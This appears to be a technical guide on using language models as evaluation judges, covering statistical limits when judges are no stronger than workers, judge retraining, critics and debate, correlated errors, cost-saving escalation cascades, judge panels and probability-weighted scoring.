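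The example above comes close to this limit. In every 100 answers, the worker gets ten wrong. The judge fails all ten, but it also fails ten correct answers. Each label used with this judge is worth 1.8 labels used alone, and no judge with 90% accuracy can improve on that for a worker with 90% accuracy.

The proof has two parts. The first uses the Cramér–Rao bound, a general lower limit on how much an unbiased estimate must vary, to show that no other unbiased estimate from the same labels and verdicts beats the weighted formula. The second finds the largest possible r²:

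1. Let x be the judge's agreement with the truth and δ be how far the worker's accuracy exceeds it. Together with q, the share of wrong answers that the judge fails, these determine r².
2. For fixed x and δ, the possible turning points of r² as q varies either give a correlation of zero or lie outside the range from 0 to 1. The maximum must therefore be at q = 0 or q = 1.
3. At q = 0, where the judge passes every wrong answer, r² never exceeds 1/9.
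4. At q = 1, where it fails every wrong answer, a turning point in δ gives at most 1/4. The highest values occur as δ approaches zero, where r² = (2x − 1)/(2x). This is 0.44 at 90% accuracy and approaches 0.5 as accuracy approaches 100%.

The limit assumes that the labelled answers are a random sample, that truth and verdict are each pass or fail, and that the judge is a black box whose error rates are not known beforehand. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), by contrast, uses information about those rates. For prediction-powered inference, letting the judge give a probability instead of a pass or fail does not raise the limit if the judge is still no better than the worker after recalibration.

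A more accurate judge raises the limit gradually. If the judge makes ε errors for every error the worker makes, each label is worth at most 2/ε labels. A judge that makes half as many errors as the worker therefore raises the limit to four. Raising it to ten requires a judge that makes at most one error for every five the worker makes. If the worker is right 95% of the time, the judge must be at least 99% accurate.

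The limit is also optimistic. In the yes-or-no case, where the worker gets right everything the judge does and more, a label is worth at most 1.125. High agreement with no overall bias can be worth nothing. Suppose a worker is right 90% of the time and a judge passes a random 90% of its answers. The judge has the correct pass rate and agrees with the truth 82% of the time, but its verdicts carry no information about which answers are right.

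Dorner and colleagues also measured r on real benchmarks. On MMLU, with GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3 70B as judges, the factor exceeded two only when one of the leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, it sometimes came close to two but never exceeded it. Using the probabilities that Llama 3.1 405B assigned to each answer raised the factor, to slightly above two for Llama 3 70B, which was about five points less accurate than the judge. These models are from 2024 or earlier. The theorem does not depend on the models' age, but newer judges may be more accurate relative to the workers they grade.

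Halving the labelling budget is still worthwhile when doctors or lawyers write the labels, but a judge that is only as good as the worker cannot replace these experts.

### Judges that learned from older workers

An operator can also train a judge for the task, but it may judge less well as workers improve. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) simulated this improvement in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, using Olympiad-style mathematics problems. The weaker group of workers, including Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2 7B, solved 17% to 26% of the problems. The stronger, mostly newer group, including Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.3 70B, solved 42% to 50%.

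The researchers paired a correct answer with an incorrect one from the same worker, then trained three models as judges on about 70,000 pairs from either the weaker or the stronger group. GPT-4o supplied examples of good and bad judgments. A judge scored a point only if it picked the correct answer in both orders, so guessing would earn about 25%. The table shows scores on new questions for judges trained both to imitate good judgments and to prefer them over bad ones.

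| Judge | Training answers | Score on weaker workers | Score on stronger workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 30.8% | 27.8% |
| | Weaker workers | 58.5% | 55.3% |
| | Stronger workers | 57.6% | 59.3% |
| Ministral 8B | None | 33.8% | 29.1% |
| | Weaker workers | 56.7% | 53.3% |
| | Stronger workers | 58.8% | 60.9% |
| Mistral Small 24B | None | 40.8% | 38.0% |
| | Weaker workers | 71.4% | 65.2% |
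| | Stronger workers | 68.5% | 71.1% |

Judges trained on weaker workers scored 3 to 6 points lower when judging stronger ones. Singh and colleagues treat this as a failure to generalise, but untrained judges also scored 3 to 5 points lower, so part of the drop is probably because stronger workers' answers are harder to judge. Retraining gives clearer evidence of a failure to generalise because it compares two judges on the same answers. Training on the stronger workers raised scores on them by 4.0, 7.6 and 5.9 points.

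Training judges on stronger workers and testing them on weaker ones did less harm than the reverse. On the weaker workers' answers, these judges ranged from 2.9 points worse to 2.1 points better than judges trained on the weaker workers. An operator who can use only one training set should therefore use answers from the newest workers. Giving an existing judge a short round of extra training may not be enough. With the second half of the recipe alone, extra training on stronger workers raised Mistral Small from 65.4% to 66.1%, while training on them from the start gave 69.7%.

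The effects were smaller on MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge. Retraining the two Mistral models with the combined recipe gained 3.2 and 4.4 points. New questions were a bigger problem than new workers. Mistral Small, trained and tested on stronger workers' mathematics answers, scored 81.3% on fresh answers to questions from its training set but 71.1% on new questions. A trained judge needs retesting when the questions change, even if the worker stays the same.

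### Making the judge's task easier than the worker's

The factor-two theorem does not apply if the judge can assess answers correctly more often than the worker can answer correctly, even when the worker is the better model overall. The most direct way to achieve this is to give the judge a reference answer. In *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024), models that had answered a question wrongly could still judge other answers to it accurately once they had the reference.

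But a reference helps only if the judge follows it. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) swapped in references that contradicted what the judges had learned in training, and the judges often failed to follow them. This failure matters most for recent facts, company-specific rules and questions where a common belief is wrong. An operator can test for it by altering some references and checking whether the verdicts change to match.

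The leniency that Lin and colleagues found is a particular problem when the worker is strong, because its mistakes are often small errors in otherwise good answers. *Judging the Judges* (2024) found that judges spotted completely wrong answers more reliably than partly wrong ones, and that small models were the most lenient. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judges without references on 5,000 prompts and found that they gave so many high scores that better and worse answers often tied.

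An expert rubric can help by replacing one difficult judgment with many easier ones. A judge that could not assess a whole treatment plan may still be able to check whether the plan names a particular drug interaction, because an expert has already decided that the interaction matters. HealthBench relies on this when the older GPT-4.1 grades newer models. A rubric also keeps the standard fixed. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that judges' preferences shifted depending on which pair of answers they saw, and that writing a rubric first and reusing it for every pair substantially reduced these shifts. However, a rubric the judge writes itself cannot supply expertise the judge lacks.

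The judge's ability doesn't matter where a program can settle a point, such as whether code passes its tests. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) uses model judges only for criteria that a program cannot compute, partly because of their cost. In one of its tests, which had models convert files, 1,802 judge calls cost more than twice as much as the conversions.

Some tasks, such as sudoku, are easier to check than to do, even without outside help. Whether this is true of a given worker's task needs testing, and Chehbouni and colleagues argue that a model's weakness at a task still counts against it as a judge of that task. The evidence from difficult programming and logic problems is more encouraging. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found that models which solved 60% to 74% of problems were right 76% to 91% of the time when checking solutions.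 Approving every solution would have been right about as often as the solver was, so the checking added information.

### Weaker judges with a strong critic

If the judge is too weak to check an answer alone, another strong model can point out what to check. This idea comes from research on scalable oversight, which studies how people or weaker models could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) reports an early large test on nine tasks. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued for answers, and judges ranging from Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself chose between two options. In "consultancy", the judge read one model's argument for one answer, while in "debate" it read arguments from two models for opposite answers.

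Debate beat consultancy on every task, but consultancy was easy to beat because the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Debate also beat a judge answering alone when the debaters could read a source article and the judge could not. When everyone had the same information, weaker judges gained little or nothing from debate. When the consultant could choose its side, judges accepted its answer as readily when it was wrong as when it was right, whereas in debate they were better at detecting wrong choices.

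Elasky and colleagues used newer models and a simpler arrangement. The worker proposes a solution and argues for it. A critic, which is the same model as the worker, says whether it agrees and why, and the judge decides whether the solution is correct. In the comparison condition, the judge sees only the worker's solution and arguments. The programming pairs worked on 976 contest problems, and the logic pairs worked on 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. The last column gives the change in macro-F1, the average of the judge's F1 scores for correct and incorrect solutions.

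| Worker and critic | Judge | Task | Worker solves | Judge solves | Gain from critic (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 73.7% | 65.2% | +7.3 to +14.0, depending on the prompt |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 (not significant) |
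| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 (not significant) |

In the three successful pairs, the critic lowered the judge's acceptance rate for wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points, without making the judge reject many more correct ones. The critic could give the judge something specific to test, such as an input that breaks the program.

In the two unsuccessful pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones. The judges also checked less for themselves. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, gpt-oss-20B worked through the problem in 67% to 82% without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. With a critic, it mostly summarised the critic's comments. Five pairs are too few to tell which of these two explanations accounts for the failures, and the method has not been comparably tested on essays or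 advice.

In the successful pairs, further rounds of argument after the first critique left the verdict unchanged 94% to 99% of the time, so an operator can use a single critique and skip the rest. Before using a critic, the operator should test whether it beats the judge on questions with known answers, and read some transcripts to see whether the judge checks the critic's claims.

### Shared errors

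A critic or second judge can only correct mistakes that it doesn't share. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions they both missed. Shared wrong answers were more common between models from the same developer or with the same underlying design, and between more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found a similar trend after removing the agreement expected from accuracy alone. Question difficulty explains little of this trend. The questions that more capable models miss tend to be harder, but similarity rose only slightly on harder questions.

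A judge from another company therefore avoids the worst overlap but isn't a fully independent check. If a leading worker and a leading judge share a misconception, the judge will pass the worker's mistake. A worker that no longer has the misconception may then score lower, as in the yes-or-no example.

Adding judges to a panel runs into the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, examined ten judges whose errors had an average correlation of 0.21 between pairs. The standard formula for the number of independent judges that k correlated ones are worth is

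k / (1 + (k − 1) × correlation) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

At the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to fewer than five independent ones. Up to 28% of the comparisons between systems showed a significant difference when the researchers assumed the judges' errors were independent, but not when they allowed for shared errors. They recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure how much the errors overlap and to choose the voting rule before applying it to new data.

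A different kind of grader may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language-model judges with decision models, a cheaper and faster type of rubric grader. When one decision model was confidently wrong, the language models made nearly all of the same errors, even at high reasoning effort. Both kinds of judge also tended to give lower scores than the human raters. The cause might be shared training, overly literal reading or conventions that the raters never wrote into the rubric, but the study could not determine which. Unwritten conventions are the easiest to fix, because an operator can ask the raters why they disagreed with the judges and add the missing rule.

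## Dividing the work between cheap and expensive judges

Stronger judges, critics and second opinions all add cost. A verdict often costs more than the answer it grades, because the judge has more to read than the worker and usually costs more per token. After its expensive file-conversion test, *Beyond Leaderboards* tracks the judge's cost separately.

Providers charge more for the tokens a model writes (output) than for the tokens it reads (input). Suppose the worker is GPT-6.2 Sol, which OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. If it reads 1,000 tokens and writes 500, its answer costs $0.002 + $0.005 = $0.007. Suppose the judge is Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic's *Pricing* lists at $4 and $20. If it reads 2,500 tokens and writes 800, its verdict costs $0.010 + $0.016 = $0.026, nearly four times as much as the answer. For 10,000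 answers, the worker costs $70 and the judge costs $260. Fable 5.2, a more capable Claude model that Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists at $8 and $40, would double the judge's cost.

Reasoning can cost more than everything else in the call. On Claude Opus 5, Anthropic turns reasoning on by default and bills it as output even when the reply doesn't show it. If the judge in the example wrote 3,000 tokens of reasoning before its 800-token reply, each verdict would cost $0.086 instead of $0.026. A lower effort setting reduces the reasoning but doesn't reliably shorten the visible reply, so the prompt should also ask for a brief explanation.

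An operator should take two discounts, neither of which changes the judge, before setting up a second one. Both companies halve their prices for batch jobs, which return results later, and most evaluations can wait. Prompt caching lets the provider reuse the beginning of a prompt that it has recently processed, and on Opus 5.5 cached tokens cost 5% of the normal input price. If 1,500 of the judge's 2,500 input tokens are fixed instructions and a rubric, caching cuts the cost of 10,000 verdicts from $260 to about $203, plus a small charge for storing the text. Running the same calls as a batch lowers it to about $102. Caching only works if the fixed text comes first in the prompt. When a judge checks ten criteria in ten separate calls, the criterion should come last so that the worker's answer, which also repeats, can be cached too.

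### Escalation

In escalation, a cheap judge sees every answer and passes the doubtful ones up to an expensive judge. If the cheap judge costs c per item, the expensive judge costs S, and the cheap judge passes up a share e of the items, then

average cost per item = c + e × S

Claude Sonnet 5.5 costs half as much as Opus 5.5, or $0.013 for the same number of tokens. If it passes up 20% of the items, the average is $0.013 + 0.2 × $0.026 = $0.0182. Claude Haiku 5.5 is far cheaper. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* gives its price as $0.10 and $0.50 per million tokens for prompts of ordinary length, a tenth of what Haiku 4.5 costs. The table uses full prices throughout:

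| Arrangement | Cost of 10,000 verdicts | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 judges everything | $260.00 | |
| Sonnet 5.5 first, 20% passed up | $182.00 | 30% |
| Haiku 5.5 first, 20% passed up | $58.50 | 77.5% |
| Haiku 5.5 first, 50% passed up | $136.50 | 47.5% |

Escalation saves money only when e is below 1 − c/S. That limit is 50% with Sonnet as the first judge and 97.5% with Haiku. Haiku's own calls cost only $6.50 of the total, so the total depends almost entirely on how many items Haiku escalates.

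The procedure has four steps:

1. People label a sample of typical answers.
2. The cheap judge gives each of these answers a verdict and a confidence between 0 and 1.
3. The operator finds the lowest confidence threshold at which the cheap judge's verdicts still agree with people often enough.
4. On new answers, a program keeps the verdicts that reach the threshold and sends the other items to the next judge.

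The last judge can either decide everything that reaches it or have a threshold of its own, with people labelling whatever is left.

### Estimating the judge's confidence

In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) first tried two obvious measures of a judge's confidence, the probability it assigned to its verdict and the number it gave when asked how sure it was. Both were much too high. On pairs of chatbot answers, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human majority 72% of the time, and its probabilities differed from its actual agreement rate by an average of 22 percentage points. For Mistral-7B, a small open model, the average difference was 37 points. Mistral-7B's probabilities were also slightly worse than chance at separating right verdicts from wrong ones, so no threshold on them would have helped.

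In their alternative, simulated annotators, the prompt includes five past choices by one human annotator, and the judge predicts which answer that person would prefer in a new pair. The judge repeats this for five annotators, and a program averages the five sets of probabilities. The answer with the higher average becomes the verdict, and that average is the confidence. If three of the simulated annotators clearly favour A and two clearly favour B, the confidence is about 0.6 and the item will probably move up to a more expensive judge. This method reduced the gap to about 10 points for GPT-4 Turbo and 8 for Mistral-7B.

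Imitating particular people probably accounts for little of the improvement. When the researchers gave the examples random labels, GPT-4 Turbo's gap still fell from 22 points to 11, so most of the gain seems to come from averaging over different prompts. This helps an operator who has only one label per item. However, the method needs the judge's token probabilities, which not every provider supplies.

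### Setting the threshold

Jung and colleagues usually use 500 labelled items to set thresholds. They start with a threshold near 1 and lower it in steps. At each step they count how often the judge disagreed with people on the items above the threshold, and calculate the highest true disagreement rate that is plausible given that count. They stop when this upper limit exceeds the rate the operator will tolerate.

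Suppose the operator tolerates 10% disagreement and uses a 90% upper limit (the counts are invented). At a threshold of 0.9, the judge is confident on 200 items and disagrees with people on 12 of them (6%). The upper limit is about 8.8%, so the threshold passes. At 0.8, the judge is confident on 250 items and disagrees on 20 (8%). The upper limit is now about 10.7%, which exceeds the 10% tolerance, so the operator goes back to the last threshold that passed.

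Each later judge has its own threshold, set using the labelled items that the earlier judges passed on to it. If the operator accepts a 10% chance that the whole cascade misses its target, that 10% is split equally among the three judges. Jung and colleagues prove that, with at least 90% probability, the cascade's verdicts will then agree with the human majority at the target rate or better.

The proof assumes that the labelled items and the new ones are random draws from the same population. It covers the verdicts as a group, so agreement can still be lower on one topic or for one worker. The agreement is with the human majority, so a verdict can match it and still be wrong. The proof also doesn't cover items on which no judge is confident enough to give a verdict.

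### How much the cheap judges kept

The researchers ran cascades of Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo on chatbot answers and on summaries of Reddit posts (TL;DR). Auto-J is a smaller set of chatbot comparisons that allows ties.

| Data | Target agreement | Items that got a verdict | Share of those verdicts from the two cheaper judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 80% | 79.1% | 88.1% |
| Chatbot Arena | 85% | 63.2% | 82.5% |
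| TL;DR | 90% | 55.7% | 56.5% |
| Auto-J | 80% | 42.6% | 71.1% |

GPT-4 Turbo alone agreed with people on about 78% of the Chatbot Arena items, so the cascade achieved higher agreement by leaving the hardest ones undecided. At the 80% target, the cheaper judges decided about 697 of every 1,000 items, GPT-4 Turbo decided 94, and 209 got no verdict.

Having people label the 209 items that the cascade declined can cost more than all the judging. Jung and colleagues paid annotators $15 an hour. If a label takes three minutes, it costs $0.75, so labelling all 209 costs about $157, while Opus 5.5 would judge all 1,000 items for $26. One label per item may not be enough, because people disagreed with one another more on the declined items. An operator can instead accept the strongest judge's verdicts on these items, but the guarantee doesn't cover them.

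Estimating confidence can also cost more than the cascade saves. With five simulated annotators and an 85% target, the cascade cost 2.8 times as much as one ordinary GPT-4 Turbo call per item. With one simulated annotator, it cost 34% less than that call, and the share of items that got a verdict fell only from 63.2% to 60.9%. These costs exclude Mistral-7B. One simulated annotator is therefore the sensible starting point.

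The 500 labels cost another $375 at the same rate. The Sonnet cascade saves $78 per 10,000 answers, so it would take about 48,000 answers to recover that cost, and the Haiku cascade would take about 19,000. For a smaller evaluation, sending everything to Opus is cheaper, unless the operator needs the labels anyway to check the judge against people.

Before buying labels, an operator can discard unsuitable cheap judges by comparing them with expensive ones. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* keeps a locally run judge for a metric if its agreement with two commercial judges is not measurably different from the agreement between those two. Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B passed on six of seven metrics when they graded feedback for dental hygiene students. No expert had graded that feedback, so the result is only weak evidence that the judges' grades are valid. Similarly, an operator who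 sets a threshold using Opus verdicts instead of human labels learns only how often the cheap judge will agree with Opus.

### When escalation fails

The worst failure is a cheap judge that is confidently wrong, because the expensive judge never sees the item. Jung and colleagues tested the three-judge cascade on 1,000 random splits of the Chatbot Arena data. When they skipped the statistics and kept any verdict whose confidence matched the target, such as 0.85 for 85% agreement, the cascade reached the target in 0.3% of splits. Choosing the lowest threshold that met the target on the labelled sample, with no allowance for chance, worked about half the time for GPT-4 Turbo alone. Their full method reached the target in 91% of splits.

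A threshold also looks better on the data used to choose it than on new data. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* gives costs both for thresholds chosen on the test items and for thresholds chosen on separate items. The second figure is the better one for budgeting. Even a perfect threshold helps little if the expensive judge makes the same errors as the cheap one, and the language models in that study largely shared their errors.

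A new worker breaks the assumption behind the guarantee. Jung and colleagues tested this case by setting thresholds on one group of workers and judging another. The cascade still met its 85% target in 91% of the splits, though it gave verdicts on only 55.4% of the items. This is encouraging, but both groups came from the same collection of chatbots, and a newer, stronger worker with subtler mistakes would be a harder test.

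The escalation rate may not reveal this problem. A jump from 20% to 35% would show that something has changed, but the cheap judge doesn't escalate the errors it is confident about, so they don't raise the rate. The operator should therefore regularly check a random sample of the verdicts that the cheap judge kept. Sending 500 of them to Opus costs $13, and people should label some as well, in case both judges make the same mistakes.

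Dividing the work can also bias a comparison between two workers. Suppose the cheap judge is lenient and sends 10% of one worker's answers and 40% of the other's to a stricter judge. The second worker could score lower just because the stricter judge grades four times as large a share of its answers. For a close comparison, the same judge should grade every answer from both workers.

### Panels of smaller judges

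A panel has several judges grade the same item and combines their verdicts by majority vote or by averaging scores. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) made the idea popular. Across six datasets, its panel of smaller models from different families did better than a single large judge, showed less bias towards its own members' families, and cost less than a seventh as much.

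Whether a panel of small judges costs less than one large judge depends on how much cheaper the small judges are. Scoring 10,000 answers with three judges at Sonnet's price would cost $390, 50% more than with Opus alone, while three at Haiku's price would cost $19.50.

The accuracy gain has held up less well. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine judges from seven families on 3,000 short language problems, such as whether one sentence follows from another, and counted the majority choice of 100 people as the correct answer. On two of the three datasets, the panel was less accurate than its best member (77.7% against 84.2%, and 88.7% against 91.2%). On the third, MNLI, the panel scored 72.0% and the best judge 71.8%, but nine judges with the same error rates and independent errors would have scored about 94%.

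Kohli argues that this doesn't contradict Verga and colleagues, since a panel can easily beat a typical judge and still lose to its own best member. Strong judges tended to miss the same items, and weaker ones diluted the best judge's vote. Weighting the votes by accuracy, or estimating each judge's error pattern, recovered at most 11% of the shortfall. The first five of the nine judges provided 90% of the panel's independent information, so the last four mostly added cost.

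But an operator has to know in advance which judge is best. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best judge on SNLI, one of the other two datasets, yet it scored only 68.3% on MNLI, almost four points below the panel. A panel protects against such a bad choice. A labelled test set from the operator's own task also does this, and lets the operator run one judge instead of nine.

Larger panels run into the same limit. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that 32 judges amounted to only about two independent votes on the same three kinds of problem. The paper also measured how well the panel reproduced the split of opinion among people, such as 60% for one answer and 40% for another. On this test, the 32 judges did as well as two to four randomly chosen people, and the paper estimates that adding any number of similar judges would barely improve this result. The choice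 of members mattered somewhat more. In panels of five or seven, replacing one or two of the most accurate judges with weaker but less redundant ones raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points.

### When a panel is worth having

Panels seem to help most when every available judge is mediocre. In *Debatable Intelligence* (2025), where judges rated debate speeches, combining three weak models (GPT-4.1 nano, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B) improved the ratings by 5 points, but combining strong models had no effect. *SLMJury* (2026) tested all ten possible three-judge panels from its five best small judges. The best panel scored 89.61%, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge. When the judges debated, they scored 0.7 to 3.3 points lower than the strongest of them did alone.

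Judges from different companies make modestly better panels than near-copies of one model. Hossain and colleagues measured an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39 between two judges whose training differed only in its random starting point, and an average of 0.24 between different models. Three near-copies are therefore worth about 1.7 independent judges, and three different models about 2.0, by the formula for correlated judges in the previous section. In *AURA-Eval* (2026), which judges the records of AI agents in risky situations, the two most accurate three-judge panels each combined OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. The chosen panel scored 74.7%, close to the 76.5% of a more expensive five-judge panel. With only 243 items, differences of this size could be due to chance.

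A single broken judge can distort a panel's mean score. If four judges score an answer 7, 7, 7 and 8 out of 10 and a fifth fails and returns 0, the mean drops to 5.8, while the median stays at 7. *RoPoLL* (2026) proves that when some judges fail in arbitrary ways, the bias of a simple panel like Verga and colleagues' has no upper limit. Using a fixed scale and checking the format of scores prevents much of the damage, and using a median or another robust average prevents most of the rest.

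A small panel can also serve as the first stage of a cascade. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) contrasts Jung and colleagues' rule, which escalates based on one judge's own uncertainty, with a rule that escalates when judges disagree. The second rule needs no token probabilities, and two judges at Haiku's price would cost $13 per 10,000 answers. But on MNLI, Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and wrong on 29 of those. Escalating every disagreement would have sent the other 681 items to the expensive judge and still missed the 29 errors. At least half of Kohli's items came from groups on which people disagreed noticeably, so the escalation rate should be lower on clearer tasks, and an operator can measure it cheaply before adopting the rule.

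## Why scores are taken at temperature zero, and what that discards

Every judge, cheap or expensive, has to turn probabilities into a verdict. When it reaches the point in its reply where the score belongs, it computes a number z, called a logit, for each token it could write next. The temperature T determines how the logits become probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

A program then draws a token at random using these probabilities. Suppose a judge scores an answer from 1 to 5. In this invented example, its logits for 3, 4 and 5 are 0.697, 2.223 and 2.179, and the logits for all other tokens are too low to matter. The table shows the chance of each score at different temperatures.

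| Temperature | Score 3 | Score 4 | Score 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19% | 41% | 40% |
| 1 | 10% | 46% | 44% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 51% | 47% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 61% | 39% |
| 0.01 | 0% | 99% | 1% |
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Dividing by a small T widens the gaps between the logits, which shifts probability toward the leading token. The formula is undefined at T = 0 because it would divide by zero, so software treats that setting as a special case and takes the token with the highest logit, which is greedy decoding. Scores can still vary at a low temperature. At 0.1, this judge would give a 5 in 39% of calls, because the logits for 4 and 5 are almost equal.

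Temperatures above 1 make unlikely tokens more probable. In *Before and After Temperature* (2026), a study of creative writing by language models, a temperature of 1.5 moved about 13 percentage points of probability from tokens that were plausible under the model to the rest.

### The case for greedy scoring

A grade should not depend on a random draw. If two workers both submitted the exact answer in the table, a judge at temperature 1 would give them different scores 58% of the time.

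Greedy decoding also makes reruns easier to compare. An operator who changes the worker's prompt and repeats the evaluation wants any change in the score to come from the worker. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) gives repeatability as its reason for using temperature zero in most of its tests. The operator has to set the temperature explicitly, since OpenAI's default was 1.0 for the judges in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026).

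Temperature zero makes judges more consistent, though a few verdicts still vary. Norman and colleagues cite earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature zero, but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. *LifeSearch* (2026) had judges check research reports against 402 rubric items three times. At temperature zero, the share of items with the same decision in all three runs rose from 94.5% to 98.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 91.3% to 94.8% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

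Random scores also add noise to comparisons between workers. At temperature 1, repeated scores for the answer in the table have a standard deviation of 0.65. If all answers were like this one and each got a single sampled score, the noise in the difference between two workers' averages over n questions would be

standard error = 0.65 × √(2/n)

With 50 questions, the judge's randomness alone gives a margin of error of about ±0.26 points, which could easily hide a real difference between two good workers. With 1,000 questions the margin is 0.06, so the argument for temperature zero is strongest for small evaluations. Randomness also matters when the scores feed further calculations. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) uses a judge's scores to estimate how much each source document contributed to a summary. After testing four temperatures with ten repeats each,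 it used 0.1 to keep those values stable.

The last reason is cost. Five verdicts per answer instead of one would raise the price of judging 10,000 answers with Opus 5.5 from $260 to $1,300 before discounts.

Consistent verdicts can still be wrong. In *LifeSearch*, Gemini 3.5 Flash without reasoning made the same decision in all three runs on 99.0% of the items, but its average accuracy was only 75.62%. Greedy decoding can also turn a random error into a systematic one. The judge in the table gives almost equal probability to 4 and 5, but at temperature zero it returns a 4 every time, so repeating the call will never show that a 5 was almost as likely.

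### Two answers with the same score

Let the answer in the table be answer X, and compare it with a second answer, Y:

| | Score 3 | Score 4 | Score 5 | Mean | Greedy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer X | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 4.34 | 4 |
| Answer Y | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 3.70 | 4 |

The judge rates X higher on average. If it drew one score for each answer, X would win 58% of the time, Y would win 11% and they would tie 31%. Greedy decoding produces a tie every time. It can also rank two answers in the opposite order from their means. A third answer with probabilities of 0.40, 0.25 and 0.35 for scores of 3, 4 and 5 has a higher mean than Y, at 3.95, but a lower greedy score, at 3.

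The remedy is to average the possible scores, weighting each by its probability:

score = Σ p(s) × s

*G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) popularised averaging a judge's possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. Liu and colleagues had noticed that one number, such as 3 on a five-point scale, often dominated a judge's scores, and that judges usually gave whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals. Both habits produce ties. On a benchmark of news summaries, weighting raised the rank correlation with human scores from 0.346 to 0.401 for GPT-3.5, but only from 0.502 to 0.514 for GPT-4. On a second measure of rank correlation, weighting lowered GPT-4's result from 0.446 to 0.418, which Liu and colleagues attributed to how that measure handles ties.

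GPT-4's token probabilities were not available at the time, so the researchers sampled 20 scores at temperature 1 and used the frequencies instead. Fewer samples may be enough, since *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models* (2023) found that results changed little with five or more. If the provider supplies token probabilities and the judge writes only a score, one call is enough.

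The same applies to a pass or fail. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) calculates the probability of a "yes" as

P(yes) = probability of all "yes" tokens / probability of all "yes" and "no" tokens

At temperature zero, a judge answers "yes" whether it gives that verdict a probability of 51% or 99%, so recording only the answer discards the difference. Measuring the probability requires adding up the probabilities of every token that expresses the verdict, such as "Yes" and "yes". The commercial interface in the study returns only the 20 most probable tokens, which is enough for yes or no but may not be for a 100-point scale.

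Tokens that are not scores can also receive some of the probability. If 5% went to those tokens, X's weighted sum would be 4.12 instead of 4.34. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) therefore rescales the score probabilities to add up to 1.

### How much the lost information is worth

TrustJudge also proves that two different probability distributions can have the same greedy score but different means, as X and Y do. A mean loses information too. A judge that puts all its probability on 4 and one that splits it evenly between 3 and 5 both have a mean of 4.

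In their tests, they counted how often a judge's separate scores for two answers conflicted with its choice between them. For Llama 3.1 70B, the conflict rate was 23.3% with ordinary scores, 15.8% with G-Eval's weighting and 14.9% with their own method, which also uses a finer scale. Most of the improvement therefore came from using the probabilities. Part of the improvement follows from how a conflict is defined, because equal scores count as a conflict whenever the judge prefers one answer, and weighted scores are rarely equal.

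Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the mean of a judge's score distribution with its greedy (temperature-zero) score, measuring how accurately each matched human preferences. They tested GPT-4o and three small open models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 answer pairs, and on the MT-Bench pairs where the human raters were unanimous. A judge earned one point for picking the preferred answer and half a point for a tie. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. When the judges scored each RewardBench answer separately, without an explanation, using the mean raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0% and Llama 3.1 8B's from 72.2% to 79.3%.

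Ties explain almost all of the gain from using the mean instead of greedy scoring. Greedy scoring tied on 17% of GPT-4o's pairs, and on those pairs the mean was higher for the right answer 72% of the time. If a tie counts as half a point, using the mean to break ties adds 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50), or 3.7 of the 4 percentage points gained. The same calculation for Llama, with ties on 35% of pairs and 69% of them resolved correctly, gives 6.7 of its 7.1 points. An operator whose workers' scores are far enough apart that they rarely tie should expect a much smaller gain.

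Subtracting a penalty for the chance of a low score raised accuracy slightly further, to 88.4% for GPT-4o and 79.9% for Llama.

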